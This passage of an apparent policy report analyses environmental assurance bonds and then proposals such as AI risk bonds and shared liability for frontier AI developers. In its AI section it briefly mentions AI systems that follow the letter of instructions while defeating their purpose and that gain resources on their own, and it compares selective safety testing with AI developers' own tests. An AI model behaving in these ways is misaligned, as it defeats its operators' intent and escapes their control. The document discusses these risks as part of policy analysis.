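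The authority could also hold back part of the bond. For coal mines, the U.S. Code (1977) requires regulators to keep the last portion until the operator's period of responsibility ends. But if the authority kept $10 million of the solvent bond for 34 years, the carrying cost would be $300,000 a year, or $10.2 million in all, more than the amount held back.

The firm remains legally liable after it gets its money back. Boyd notes that a company that buys the whole business normally takes on its liabilities too, but this doesn't help if the owners have dissolved the firm. The authority could make the last refund conditional on the firm paying into an industry fund or buying insurance, which Early prefers for uncertain harms with a long delay, though nobody would know what to charge.

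### Several firms and one polluted aquifer

Suppose three firms sell the same solvent around one town, and cleaning the contaminated wells costs $25 million. Each can truthfully say that the solvent might have come from the other two. An authority that had to prove its case against each firm separately might end up refunding all three.

British courts faced this problem with workers who had breathed asbestos at several workplaces. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held that a mesothelioma victim could recover in full from any employer that had negligently exposed him, even though doctors couldn't determine whose fibers had caused the cancer. McIntyre contrasts this rule with the one for asbestosis, a lung disease that gets worse with each exposure, so each employer pays only for its own share.

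Contaminated wells are more like asbestosis, because each firm's solvent adds to the total. The authority could divide the bill by local sales, so firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market would forfeit $12.5 million, $7.5 million and $5 million. The town gets its money, but a firm that sells its solvent in leakproof drums pays for its rivals' leaks, so it has less reason to use them. Requiring each firm to add a distinctive chemical marker would restore the incentive, if that is chemically possible. *Fairchild* is also less help with common cancers, because almost all mesothelioma comes from asbestos, whereas a victim of a common cancer would first have to show that solvent caused it, whichever firm sold the solvent.

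### Trials that can't rule everything out

Trials can rule out a particular harm under particular conditions, but they can't show that the solvent is harmless. If all 300 of the firm's test sites are clean, and they are typical of the places where people will use the solvent, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the solvent contaminates fewer than about 1 percent of sites. (If the rate were 1 percent, all 300 sites would be clean only about one time in twenty.) If customers use the solvent at 5,000 sites, nearly 50 of them could still be contaminated.

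No firm could pass a refund test that demanded proof of safety, so the money would never be returned. Costanza and Cornwell would instead require the firm to show only that the damage will be less than the authority first assumed. In practice, the authority would list the credible harms on which it based the bond, and the firm would earn a refund for each one it ruled out or reduced. The drawback is that nobody at the refund hearing has to consider harms that aren't on the list.

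A bond encourages research, as Perrings intended, but only research that is likely to shrink the bond. The firm can test the solvent on favorable soils, stop the trial early or use instruments that miss low concentrations. It can also repeat a trial until it gets the answer it wants. If each trial has a 20 percent chance of missing a real leak, a firm that runs five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean result to submit. (Safety tests that AI developers run on their own models raise similar doubts.)

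The authority can make this harder by requiring the firm to register every trial before it starts and to submit all the results. It can also choose the laboratory and make the firm pay for the work. Employees who know about hidden results need protection as well. Cranor describes an American law that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Under a similar rule, if the authority fined the solvent firm the $60 million it had wrongly recovered, an employee who exposed a hidden trial could receive $6 million to $18 million.

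None of this helps if the firm never investigates questions whose answers could count against it. Public researchers could investigate them instead, paid from the interest on the bond, as Perrings proposed. At 5 percent, a $100 million bond would provide $5 million a year. But the authority would then have its own reason to keep the bond large, because a larger bond would fund more research.

### An authority that keeps the money

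The disputed $60 million would earn $3 million a year for the authority's research budget, which gives the authority a reason to keep it. This is a version of the moral hazard that Shogren and colleagues identified. Under US federal coal-mining rules (eCFR), the operator makes the bond payable to the regulatory authority. Even officials who gain nothing from the money may prefer to keep it, because they could face a scandal if they refund it by mistake but probably not if they wrongly refuse.

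Boyd sees little reason to fear confiscation if the agreement sets clear conditions and independent courts can enforce them. The C & K Coal ruling supports this, and Boyd found little evidence of authorities using environmental bonds for claims outside the agreement. But a court can more easily judge whether a company has replanted a hillside than whether a solvent will ever reach an aquifer. Even for mines, a 1987 government audit found the Forest Service's reclamation standards "generally subjective and difficult to measure".

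Many existing bonds are "penal", which means that the operator loses the whole sum if it fails to do what it promised, even if the failure costs much less to put right. Boyd defends this as a penalty that both sides accept in advance. But forfeiture should normally equal the cost of the damage, because taking $100 million over a $25 million leak would give the firm a strong reason to hide the leak and the authority a strong reason to find one.

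An authority can also do harm by delaying, since each month without a decision on the $60 million costs the firm $150,000. The Alabama Administrative Code gives coal regulators 60 days from a complete application to decide, or 30 days from the end of public comments if that is later. They must give reasons and recommend any corrections the operator needs to make. In the solvent example, an authority that missed its deadline could pay the firm's carrying cost until it decided. An automatic refund would be a worse penalty for delay because it would leave the town unprotected.

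A separate trust fund, as in Lin's scheme for nanomaterials, would remove the authority's most direct temptation to withhold refunds. Smith argues that futures markets tied to a bond would also give private traders a reason to enforce the agreement, but this would work only if enough people wanted to trade futures on the bond for a single solvent. Shogren and colleagues also considered rank-order tournaments, which reward participants for how well they do relative to one another. If the authority had to share out a fixed sum among several firms, it couldn't gain by marking them all down. But this needs several comparable firms, and the best of a bad group would still get a refund.

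The authority can also be biased toward leniency. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don’t environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government maximizing its revenue may reasonably ask a mining or drilling firm for less than the full cleanup cost. A government that wants the solvent factory's taxes might be equally lenient about refunds. The firm will appeal if the authority is too strict, but nobody has the same financial reason to appeal if it is too lenient. The local residents' right to object and demand a hearing is therefore as important as the firm's right to go to court.

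### What happens to lawsuits

Kysar asks whether a bond would replace ordinary lawsuits, and whether a firm could deduct any forfeited money from what a court ordered it to pay. The law that creates the bond should settle both questions.

Replacing lawsuits with bonds would be a mistake. Lawsuits can deal with harms that the bond doesn't cover because the authority didn't foresee them. They also uncover information, because each side can demand the other's documents before trial. Cranor notes that this process has brought hidden evidence about asbestos, lead and vinyl chloride to public attention in the United States.

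The amount of security a firm posts doesn't usually cap what it owes. Boyd lists exceptions for nuclear plants and for ships and offshore facilities that handle oil. The oil cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. With a worst-case bond, a cap would limit what the firm owes only if the authority had underestimated the worst case, which is when the public would most need the firm to remain liable.

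Subtracting the forfeited money from a court award is fair if both cover the same harm. Suppose the authority spends $25 million of the bond on cleaning the wells, and a court then awards the town $25 million for the same work and its residents $10 million for their illnesses. Without a deduction, the firm would pay $60 million for $35 million of harm. The deduction would cancel the town's $25 million award, and the firm would still owe the residents $10 million.

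The residents may have trouble collecting that money, because a bond pays only the people its terms cover. In *Long v. City of Midway* (1983), people with injury claims tried to collect from a construction project's bond. A Georgia court refused because the bond protected suppliers of labor and materials, and injury claims might have used it up. The solvent bond should therefore state whether residents can claim, and whether the clean-up is paid for first.

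Residents would also need a simple way to claim. Cranor thinks a bonding scheme should come with a quick compensation system, and cites research finding that 4 percent or fewer of patients with clear malpractice injuries approach a lawyer. The American program for vaccine injuries pays almost automatically for injuries on an official list. A list for a new solvent would start nearly empty, but the bond could define the harm broadly. In 1996 an English court held an asbestos manufacturer liable for mesothelioma in people who had lived near its factory as children, because the company should have foreseen some kind of lung injury, even though nobody knew about mesothelioma at the time. A bond against "illness from contaminated water" would cover a disease that nobody had predicted in the same way, though a surety would charge more for the broader coverage.

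A refund should not help the firm in court. The panel decides only how much security the public needs given the present evidence, and a resident who falls ill later may have better evidence.

### Harm that money can't repair

If the solvent wiped out a species of river mussel, the authority would have no repair bill to charge to the bond. It would have to set the forfeiture in advance, so a penal bond makes sense here. The firm might agree to lose $35 million if its solvent caused the extinction. This would give the firm a reason to be careful, and the authority could spend the money on protecting other rivers, although it could not bring the mussel back.

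Even as a deterrent, a bond has limits when the ecosystem is large. Robert Costanza, in an account of the Deepwater Horizon spill that Cranor reproduces, valued the Mississippi River Delta at between $330 billion and $1.3 trillion. The lower figure is more than BP was worth, so the company could not have posted a bond covering the delta's permanent loss.

The money is more useful if the authority can spend it before the harm becomes permanent. When solvent first appeared in the river, the authority might draw $2 million from the bond to treat the water and move some of the mussels to a hatchery, without waiting to prove lasting damage. The terms of the bond would have to allow this, and the authority might have to repay the firm after a false alarm. A few years without harm should never be enough for a refund when the first failure could be irreversible.

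Acting against a product is also easier while it is still uncommon. Kysar points out that by the time people were debating whether to remove asbestos, it was already in schools, hospitals and homes, and removing it created new hazards. A rich firm could post the bond and put its solvent into thousands of factories before the first refund hearing. The authority therefore needs a separate power to limit sales until the firm has produced the evidence.

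## Checking whether bonds change what firms do

An official deciding whether to require the solvent bond would want evidence that bonds have changed how firms behave. No government appears to have required a bond set at a true worst-case amount, so the evidence comes from a computer game in which people ran an imaginary company, and from real bonds much smaller than the worst case.

### A simulated firm

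Cornwell and Costanza recruited 36 volunteers, including EPA staff, public policy students in Maryland, and students and faculty at a Maryland biological laboratory and the University of Stockholm. The volunteers played 101 games, each covering 60 simulated years. The player chose how much a firm produced and how much it spent on reducing waste. At first, the firm paid for environmental damage after causing it. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game took a bond of 1,400 from the firm's assets, and payments for damage came out of the bond from then on. Each year the firm received a quarter of the interest and a refund that was larger if it had discharged less waste.

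A player's score was the firm's total profit divided by its total waste. Cornwell and Costanza also ran the game 33 times with nobody playing, and the firm scored 9.7 on average with the bond and 4.6 without it, because of the game's starting conditions and the interest on the bond. They subtracted these baselines from the players' scores. After this adjustment, players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the bond as with it.

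However, subtracting the baseline doesn't fully correct the score, because the score is a ratio. Suppose a player halves the firm's waste in both periods without changing its profit. The score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 before the bond and from 9.7 to 19.4 after it, so the same improvement earns an adjusted score of 4.6 in one period and 9.7 in the other. This effect probably explains some of the reported gain, but not all of it. At a mid-range level of uncertainty, the published regression lines give adjusted scores of about 2.5 without the bond and 9.4 with it. Players' full scores were therefore 54 percent above the unmanned firm's before the bond and 96 percent above after it.

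Learning may explain part of what remains. The bond always came second, so every player had at least 20 simulated years of practice before it began. Each extra game added about one point to a player's score. The bond's effect in the statistical models was seven to eight points, so learning could explain all of it only if players learned much faster within a game than between games. But the game also paused to announce the bond, which gave players a chance to rethink their strategy. If half the players had started with the bond, or had gone through the same pause without one, the experiment could have separated these effects.

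The instructions may have influenced the players too. Cornwell and Costanza told them to maximize profits, but added that they might want to think about minimizing environmental damage. The players also knew that the game compared two ways of controlling pollution. In their statistical tests, Cornwell and Costanza treated about 200 half-games as separate observations although only 36 people played them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

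Cornwell and Costanza had expected the bond to help most when uncertainty was high, but they found no significant relationship between uncertainty and the adjusted scores in either period. In the game, "uncertainty" was a number between 0 and 1 that reduced what the firm paid for a given amount of damage, representing the chance of escaping detection or winning in court. Before the bond, each unit of waste discharged cost the firm 4 when uncertainty was zero and almost nothing when it was close to 1. Under the bond, each unit cost the firm 1 in lost refunds, regardless of uncertainty. Leaving aside interest and the extra charges for environmental disasters, the bond was the stronger incentive only when uncertainty was above 0.75.

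The players may not have noticed, because nobody told them how uncertain their game was. The design also seems to have been flawed. In the largest regression, going from the lowest uncertainty to the highest adds 107 points to the predicted score, and delaying the bond by 20 years subtracts 106. Scores rarely passed 40, so effects that large suggest that the two variables were almost perfectly correlated. The program probably used one random number to set both, so that high uncertainty always came with a late bond. If so, the experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of uncertainty even if the players had known about it.

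The game left out two of the hardest features of a worst-case bond. Players couldn't pay for research that would reduce the bond, which was the response Perrings most wanted. They could also easily afford the bond, which took 1,400 of the firm's 5,000 in starting assets, whereas the solvent firm has $20 million and needs $100 million for its bond. Cornwell and Costanza called their results preliminary but encouraging, which is fair as a judgment about whether people handle waste differently once their money is already on deposit.

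### Why real bonds are too small

The operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado used cyanide to extract gold from heaps of ore, and contaminated water escaped into nearby streams. The company went bankrupt in 1992. Its bonds came to about $5 million, or about 3 percent of the more than $150 million that the clean-up has cost.

Indonesia collected deposits from logging companies and promised to return them if the companies replanted, but it set the deposits below the cost of replanting. Suppose replanting a hectare costs $500 and the deposit is $300. The company saves $200 by leaving the land bare, and the government has only $300 to replant it. Foresters know roughly what it costs to plant trees, so ignorance of the cost can't explain why the deposit was too low.

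Texas has the same problem with its oil and gas wells, which can leak methane and contaminated water if nobody plugs them. State law fixes the bond amounts, which legislators last revised in 1991, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. An operator with up to ten wells can cover them with one $25,000 bond. The Sierra Club, which was lobbying for larger bonds, told legislators that plugging one well had cost an average of $23,000 in recent years. At that average, plugging ten would cost $230,000, about nine times the bond. Consumer prices have more than doubled since 1991, so the bonds have lost over half their real value.

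Political pressure tends to keep bonds low because the costs and benefits fall on different people at different times. An operator knows what a larger bond would cost each year and has good reason to lobby against it. The taxpayers who will pay to plug an abandoned well in twenty years don't know that they will be the ones paying. A politician who keeps bonds small can take credit for jobs now and will probably have left office when the wells need plugging. The government's interest in royalties and taxes, which Davis and Yang studied, adds to this pressure.

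Regulators sometimes lack the power to resist this pressure. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, cannot raise bond amounts set by statute. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) notes that any change must wait for the legislature, whose next session begins in January 2027.

The cost estimates can also be too low. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, which drew on records from 30 state and federal agencies, concluded that plugging and cleaning up American wells would almost certainly cost more than official estimates, perhaps by tens of billions of dollars. Some states don't fully count the cost of cleaning up pollution, and regulators have yet to find many of the abandoned wells.

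Some governments have tightened their rules. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells (Environmental Defense Fund, *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*, 2026). On federal land, the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, and officials can ask for more if the operator has a history of violations or they expect unusually high clean-up costs (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, 2026). These rules bring bonds closer to the expected cost of closing wells, but that cost is well below the worst case.

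The pressure to keep a worst-case bond low would be greater. An official asking for $230,000 to plug ten wells can show the legislature invoices from similar jobs, but one asking for $95 million against the solvent's unknown effects has only a conjecture, and the firm can truthfully reply that nothing like it has ever happened. Legislators could reduce the pressure by writing the calculation method into law and linking any fixed amounts to inflation. They could also require the authority to publish the gap between each bond and the authority's estimate of the damage, so that a decision to leave the public exposed would at least be visible.

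### What happened when Texas required bonds

Even these small bonds changed the Texas oil industry. In June 2001 the state extended a partial bonding requirement to all operators. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The Railroad Commission assigns the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. For a year, firms with bonds operated alongside similar firms that didn't yet need them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this timetable to measure the bonds' effects.

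Boomhower treats the requirement as a form of insurance. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's short account of the study, explains that premiums depended on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. The requirement would therefore be expensive for a firm with few assets and a poor record, even if the bond was small.

The results below come from Boomhower's online appendix. An orphan well is one that a firm leaves unplugged when it goes out of business, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.

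| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry | From about 10 percent a year to 16 percent | Before the rule and during its first year |
| Output of the smallest 80 percent of firms | Down about 5 percent | Firms with and without bonds in the same month |
| Orphan wells per lease | Down 65 percent | Firms that left in the three years before and after March 2003 |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25 percent | Three years before and after June 2001 |
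| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent | Five years before and after June 2001 |

The smallest firms were the most likely to leave. In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry, compared with about 17 percent the year before and 8 percent the year after. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left that year, the same as the year before. The smallest firms had annual revenue of less than about $27,000, so even the minimum bond of $25,000 was nearly a year's revenue for them.

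The smallest 60 percent of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to other companies during the rollout, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. For their best leases, the rate rose from 3.9 percent to 12.8 percent. Most of the production these firms lost moved to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production stopped. According to the American Economic Association's account, the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Some of the environmental improvement therefore came from a change in who was drilling rather than from the same firms taking more care.

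The evidence is strongest for departures and output, because firms could not choose their compliance dates. The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed, so something else that happened around 2001 could have affected them. Boomhower checked the other rules the Railroad Commission introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Using neighboring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts from 69 percent to 51 percent, which is still large. But Boomhower couldn't reliably match each accident to a firm, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and can't be used to tell whether the newly bonded firms were responsible for the fall.

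The most useful finding for a bond authority is that a bond much smaller than the damage can still change an industry, as critics of worst-case bonds would expect. But such a bond doesn't cover most of the damage, and Oil & Gas Watch reports that the state's backlog of abandoned wells is still growing.

The study is less informative about the solvent, because sureties had experience with Texas wells but have none with a new compound. The Texas requirement also happened to favor cleaner firms, because the companies that could most easily get bonds had better environmental records. A bond requirement for the solvent could instead put the safest maker at a disadvantage if that maker were a small company.

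### Selling the liability

A firm can also avoid clean-up costs by selling the asset before they fall due. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a later working paper on American oil and gas, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells often change hands, especially low-revenue wells, which are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar wells that didn't change hands, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

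This is the opposite of what happened during the Texas rollout, when good wells moved to stronger companies. The two findings are compatible because a requirement that weak firms can't meet pushes wells towards firms that can, but security that doesn't cover the cost of plugging lets weaker companies outbid stronger ones for old wells. An old well is worth more to a company that can avoid the plugging bill by going bankrupt than to one that will have to pay it.

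The solvent firm could similarly sell the product to a new company with no other assets if, in the seventh year, it suspected from its own monitoring that the compound was approaching the town's wells. A full worst-case bond would still protect the town if the authority kept the old bond until the buyer posted a new one. With a smaller bond, the authority would also need to keep the seller liable for damage from the solvent it had already sold. Otherwise the firm could take its profits and leave the shortfall to a company that couldn't pay.

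### A guarantee for deep-sea mining

As with the solvent, there is no record of the damage deep-sea mining would do. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) calls it an activity that nobody has undertaken before. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, is negotiating rules that would require each contractor to provide an "environmental performance guarantee".

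*The Pew Charitable Trust's Commentary on the Revised Consolidated Text* (2025) reproduces a November 2024 draft of the requirement, under which the guarantee would equal the forecast cost of carrying out the contractor's closure and emergency plans. Earlier wording specified the closure work, including removing equipment and then monitoring and managing any remaining environmental effects. A draft standard from the International Seabed Authority (2022) would have set the amount at 100 percent of the estimated costs, using an independently validated method. That is much better than the Texas bonds, but it would fully cover only the expected cost of closing a mine, rather than the worst damage mining might do.

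The draft includes several features that a worst-case bond would need. The Seabed Authority would review the amount of the guarantee when the closure plan changed or after an assessment of the contractor's performance. It would return the money as the contractor met its obligations and keep some or all of it if the contractor didn't. Negotiators were also considering whether the contractor must top up the guarantee after the Seabed Authority drew on it.

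But the guarantee largely leaves out the unprecedented part of the harm. The Pew Charitable Trusts point out that it would not cover liability from surveys before production, test mining, or production itself. If a cloud of sediment from the mining machines smothered animals far from the site, the guarantee would help only if the closure or emergency plan had provided for such damage. In the solvent example, this would be like requiring the firm to post a bond for dismantling its factory and responding to spills, but not for cleaning up the aquifer. Pew warns that the gap could leave the Seabed Authority itself with a financial liability.

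Negotiators also hadn't settled when the contractor must provide the guarantee. It could be due when the contract is signed or shortly before commercial production starts. With the later deadline, a company could carry out test mining, decide that the business was unprofitable and leave without having posted any security. Test mining is also when contractors would learn most about the damage. A worst-case bond would start at that stage, sized to the small area at risk, and the test results would help set the bond for full production.

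By June 2026, negotiators still hadn't agreed on a name for the guarantee. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) lists "Decommissioning and Emergency Response Guarantee" and "Closure Guarantee" as alternatives to the original name. Either would describe the narrower coverage more accurately. Under the draft, if the company providing the guarantee came under new control, officials would check whether it could still pay. One proposal would also require the contractor to lodge a new guarantee.

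The 2026 annual session ended without agreement on the mining rules, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Seabed Authority's Council, which negotiates the rules, will next meet in March and July 2027. The United States has begun its own process for licensing mining in international waters. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), from the campaign group the Center for Biological Diversity, describes this as a threat to the international system and says that more than 40 governments have taken positions against such mining.

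A second licensing route could also weaken the guarantee, because negotiators will have a harder time insisting on a large one from everyone else if a company can get an American license with less security. For now, the draft shows what governments are willing to consider for an unprecedented activity, but nobody can observe how mining companies respond until the rules take effect and a contractor has to put up the money.

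### How an authority could test a worst-case bond

The real bonds described here guarantee specific work, such as plugging a well, and the amount doesn't fall when the firm learns that its activity is safer than people feared. They therefore can't show whether a worst-case bond would lead firms to do more research. An authority introducing such bonds could find out by copying the Texas timetable and assigning firms different starting dates at random. It could then compare firms with and without bonds in the same year, recording how much each spent on safety trials, how often an independent laboratory confirmed the results, and which firms abandoned their products. It would also need to record the products that firms never launched, or it would miss much of the loss the bonds caused.

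Measuring the effect on disasters would be much harder. Suppose 100 firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing the worst case, and bonds would cut that chance in half. Over ten years, the authority should expect an average of one disaster without bonds and half a disaster with them. The chance of having no disasters in that time would be 37 percent without bonds and 61 percent with them, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the bonds had worked. The authority would have to rely on more common events, such as small leaks and broken safety rules. These are useful only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones, which engineers would have to establish separately for each hazard.

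## What has been proposed to make AI developers able to pay

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to hold insurance, a bond or any other financial assurance against the harm their models might do. In Texas, by contrast, even the smallest oil driller has to post financial security before it can operate.

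Existing laws mostly require disclosure. By August 2026, three American states had statutes on frontier AI safety and Congress was considering many proposals, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California's SB 53 sets deadlines that depend on how serious the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to document and report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is still uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers also document their safety practices. Better records would help victims prove a case, but would not ensure that the developer has enough money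 to pay them.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become more cautious about AI. In July 2026, they were reportedly preparing to exclude it from coverage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

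Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes specialty insurers and start-ups entering the market to cover AI risks that other insurers exclude. Trout works for one such company. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the American government to help build a stronger insurance market. But much of this concerns ordinary businesses that use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about the companies that build frontier models.

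Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided more direct evidence when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It warned that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it had also promised to cover other parties' losses without a cap (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

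Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could pay for the copyright settlement itself. For a sense of what a catastrophe might cost, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. Anthropic's money would just about cover the cost of Katrina, but less than 1 percent of the cost of the pandemic.

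### Selling the risk to investors

Two proposals from 2026 would raise the money from investors by adapting the catastrophe bond. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) deals with systems already in use. It sets aside the debate over whether AI could threaten humanity and focuses on misbehavior that developers can't fully prevent. For example, an AI system might follow the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose, or keep giving confident wrong answers where accuracy matters.

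The developer defines the bad outcome that its bond will cover and how severe it must be to trigger a payment. An independent auditor reviews this definition and the developer's risk management, then rates the bond. Investors put up the money, which stays in escrow. If the defined outcome occurs, some or all of the money goes to the victims without a long lawsuit. Otherwise the investors get it back with a return.

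To work out the return, Papyshev and colleagues model a cautious investor choosing between the bond and a safe asset. If the bond were the better choice, more investors would buy it and its return would fall until the two were equally attractive. In plain notation, that happens when:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

- p is the chance, in the investor's opinion, that the bond pays out to victims and the investor loses everything.
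- R is what the investor gets back per dollar if the bond doesn't pay out.
- r is what the safe asset pays back per dollar.
- a measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

Suppose the safe asset earns 4 percent and a equals 1. Investors who see a 2 percent chance of a payout will want a return of 7.8 percent, and those who see a 5 percent chance will want 14.1 percent. The developer can therefore save money by making its system safer or by disclosing more about it, because investors who understand a system better usually see less chance of an extreme result. But the return depends on what investors believe, so a developer could also benefit from making a dangerous system look predictable.

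Developers who write their own triggers could make them too narrow. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return if that happens, but in their own model a narrower trigger lowers the return because it reduces p, the probability of a payout. Investors might well dislike vague wording, but they have no reason to object to a bond that hardly ever pays victims. Only the auditors could prevent developers from setting such narrow triggers. Papyshev and colleagues would protect the auditors' independence by assigning them in rotation from an approved pool and barring them from selling the developer other services.

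AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies a similar structure to much larger disasters, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that severely damages a power grid. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. Part of the coupon depends on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so safer developers pay less. Developers might buy this protection voluntarily, or regulators could require a minimum amount for a license.

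AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

- **A court award.** This is likely to be accurate, but victims could wait years for their money.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Payment would be faster, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- **Total AI losses across the industry.** Nobody has to trace the harm to one company, but a careless developer shares the cost of its failures with the others.

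A bond could also combine them, with a measurable event moving the money into escrow and a court later releasing it.

The amount of collateral depends on what developers might be willing to pay. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year, plus another four to six times that to compensate them for an unfamiliar risk, for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. At that rate, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 4 percent of the damage from another Hurricane Katrina.

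AI Frontiers also suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors, like sureties, may refuse simply because they have no record to judge by. They also have a reason to avoid these bonds that doesn't apply to hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably bring down AI share prices at the same time. AI Frontiers argues that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks.

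### Why it matters whose money it is

A catastrophe bond and an assurance bond can each provide $100 million for victims, but they give the developer different reasons to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that would use up the whole $100 million.

| | Assurance bond | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the $100 million | The developer | Investors |
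| What the developer pays each year | $3 million in carrying cost | $12 million in coupons |
| Who loses the $100 million in a disaster | The developer | Investors |

The carrying cost is based on the same three-percentage-point gap as the solvent example, and the coupon is the midpoint of AI Frontiers' range. The developer pays more each year for the catastrophe bond because investors take the loss.

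If a precaution cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent, an assurance bond would reduce the developer's expected loss from $2 million to $1 million a year, even if nobody outside the company knew about the precaution. With a catastrophe bond, the developer would save nothing on the $100 million unless the precaution improved its score. If the score fully reflected the improvement, the coupon would fall from $12 million to $6 million. A catastrophe bond can therefore save a developer a lot of money for visible precautions and nothing for hidden ones, so its effect on safety depends on the quality of the index.

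The developer would still have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including its reputation and its liability for damage above $100 million. AI Frontiers explicitly proposes transferring the risk to investors, which may be the only way to pay victims if the developer has too little money of its own.

### Making competitors pay the excess

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. They would pay only after the damage occurred. Courts would decide whether the developer was liable, and a formula would divide the unpaid amount among the others according to how risky each one is. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, which pay into a fund that covers claims when a competitor becomes insolvent.

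For example, if a developer with $50 billion caused $125 billion of damage, its competitors would owe $75 billion between them. A competitor with a 40 percent share under the formula would pay $30 billion for an accident it had no part in. Friedman sees this as an advantage, because it would give the companies that best understand the technology a reason to monitor one another. They might share safety tools or agree to outside audits, steps that developers racing to release the most capable model have little reason to take alone. Such agreements might need an exemption from antitrust rules.

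A developer might take more risks if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge the others only after the developer has exhausted its own money. But bankrupting the developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous company acquire its staff and technology. Friedman therefore also considers charging the others earlier and making the developer repay them over time.

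The formula is a weak point because the factors Friedman suggests, such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, mostly measure how big a company is. A developer that spent heavily on safety would get no credit unless the formula also included the results of that spending. The timing is also poor, because competitors would have to raise the money just after a disaster that had probably reduced their own value. Even shared among companies, the largest losses would remain mostly uncovered, since five companies with $131 billion each could pay about 4 percent of what the pandemic cost the United States.

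Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* also proposes collecting money after the damage, but for the state governments that had to deal with it. The proposal is modeled on a Vermont law for recovering the costs of climate change from companies responsible for very large amounts of greenhouse gas.

### A liability bill that doesn't check who can pay

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants American states to make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Under its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model was defective. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths,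 injuries or property damage can add up over 12 months.

The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. If several of them contributed to the model that did the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run or modify it. A developer that does this would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. Injured people could sue individually or as a group, and a state's attorney general could seek civil penalties.

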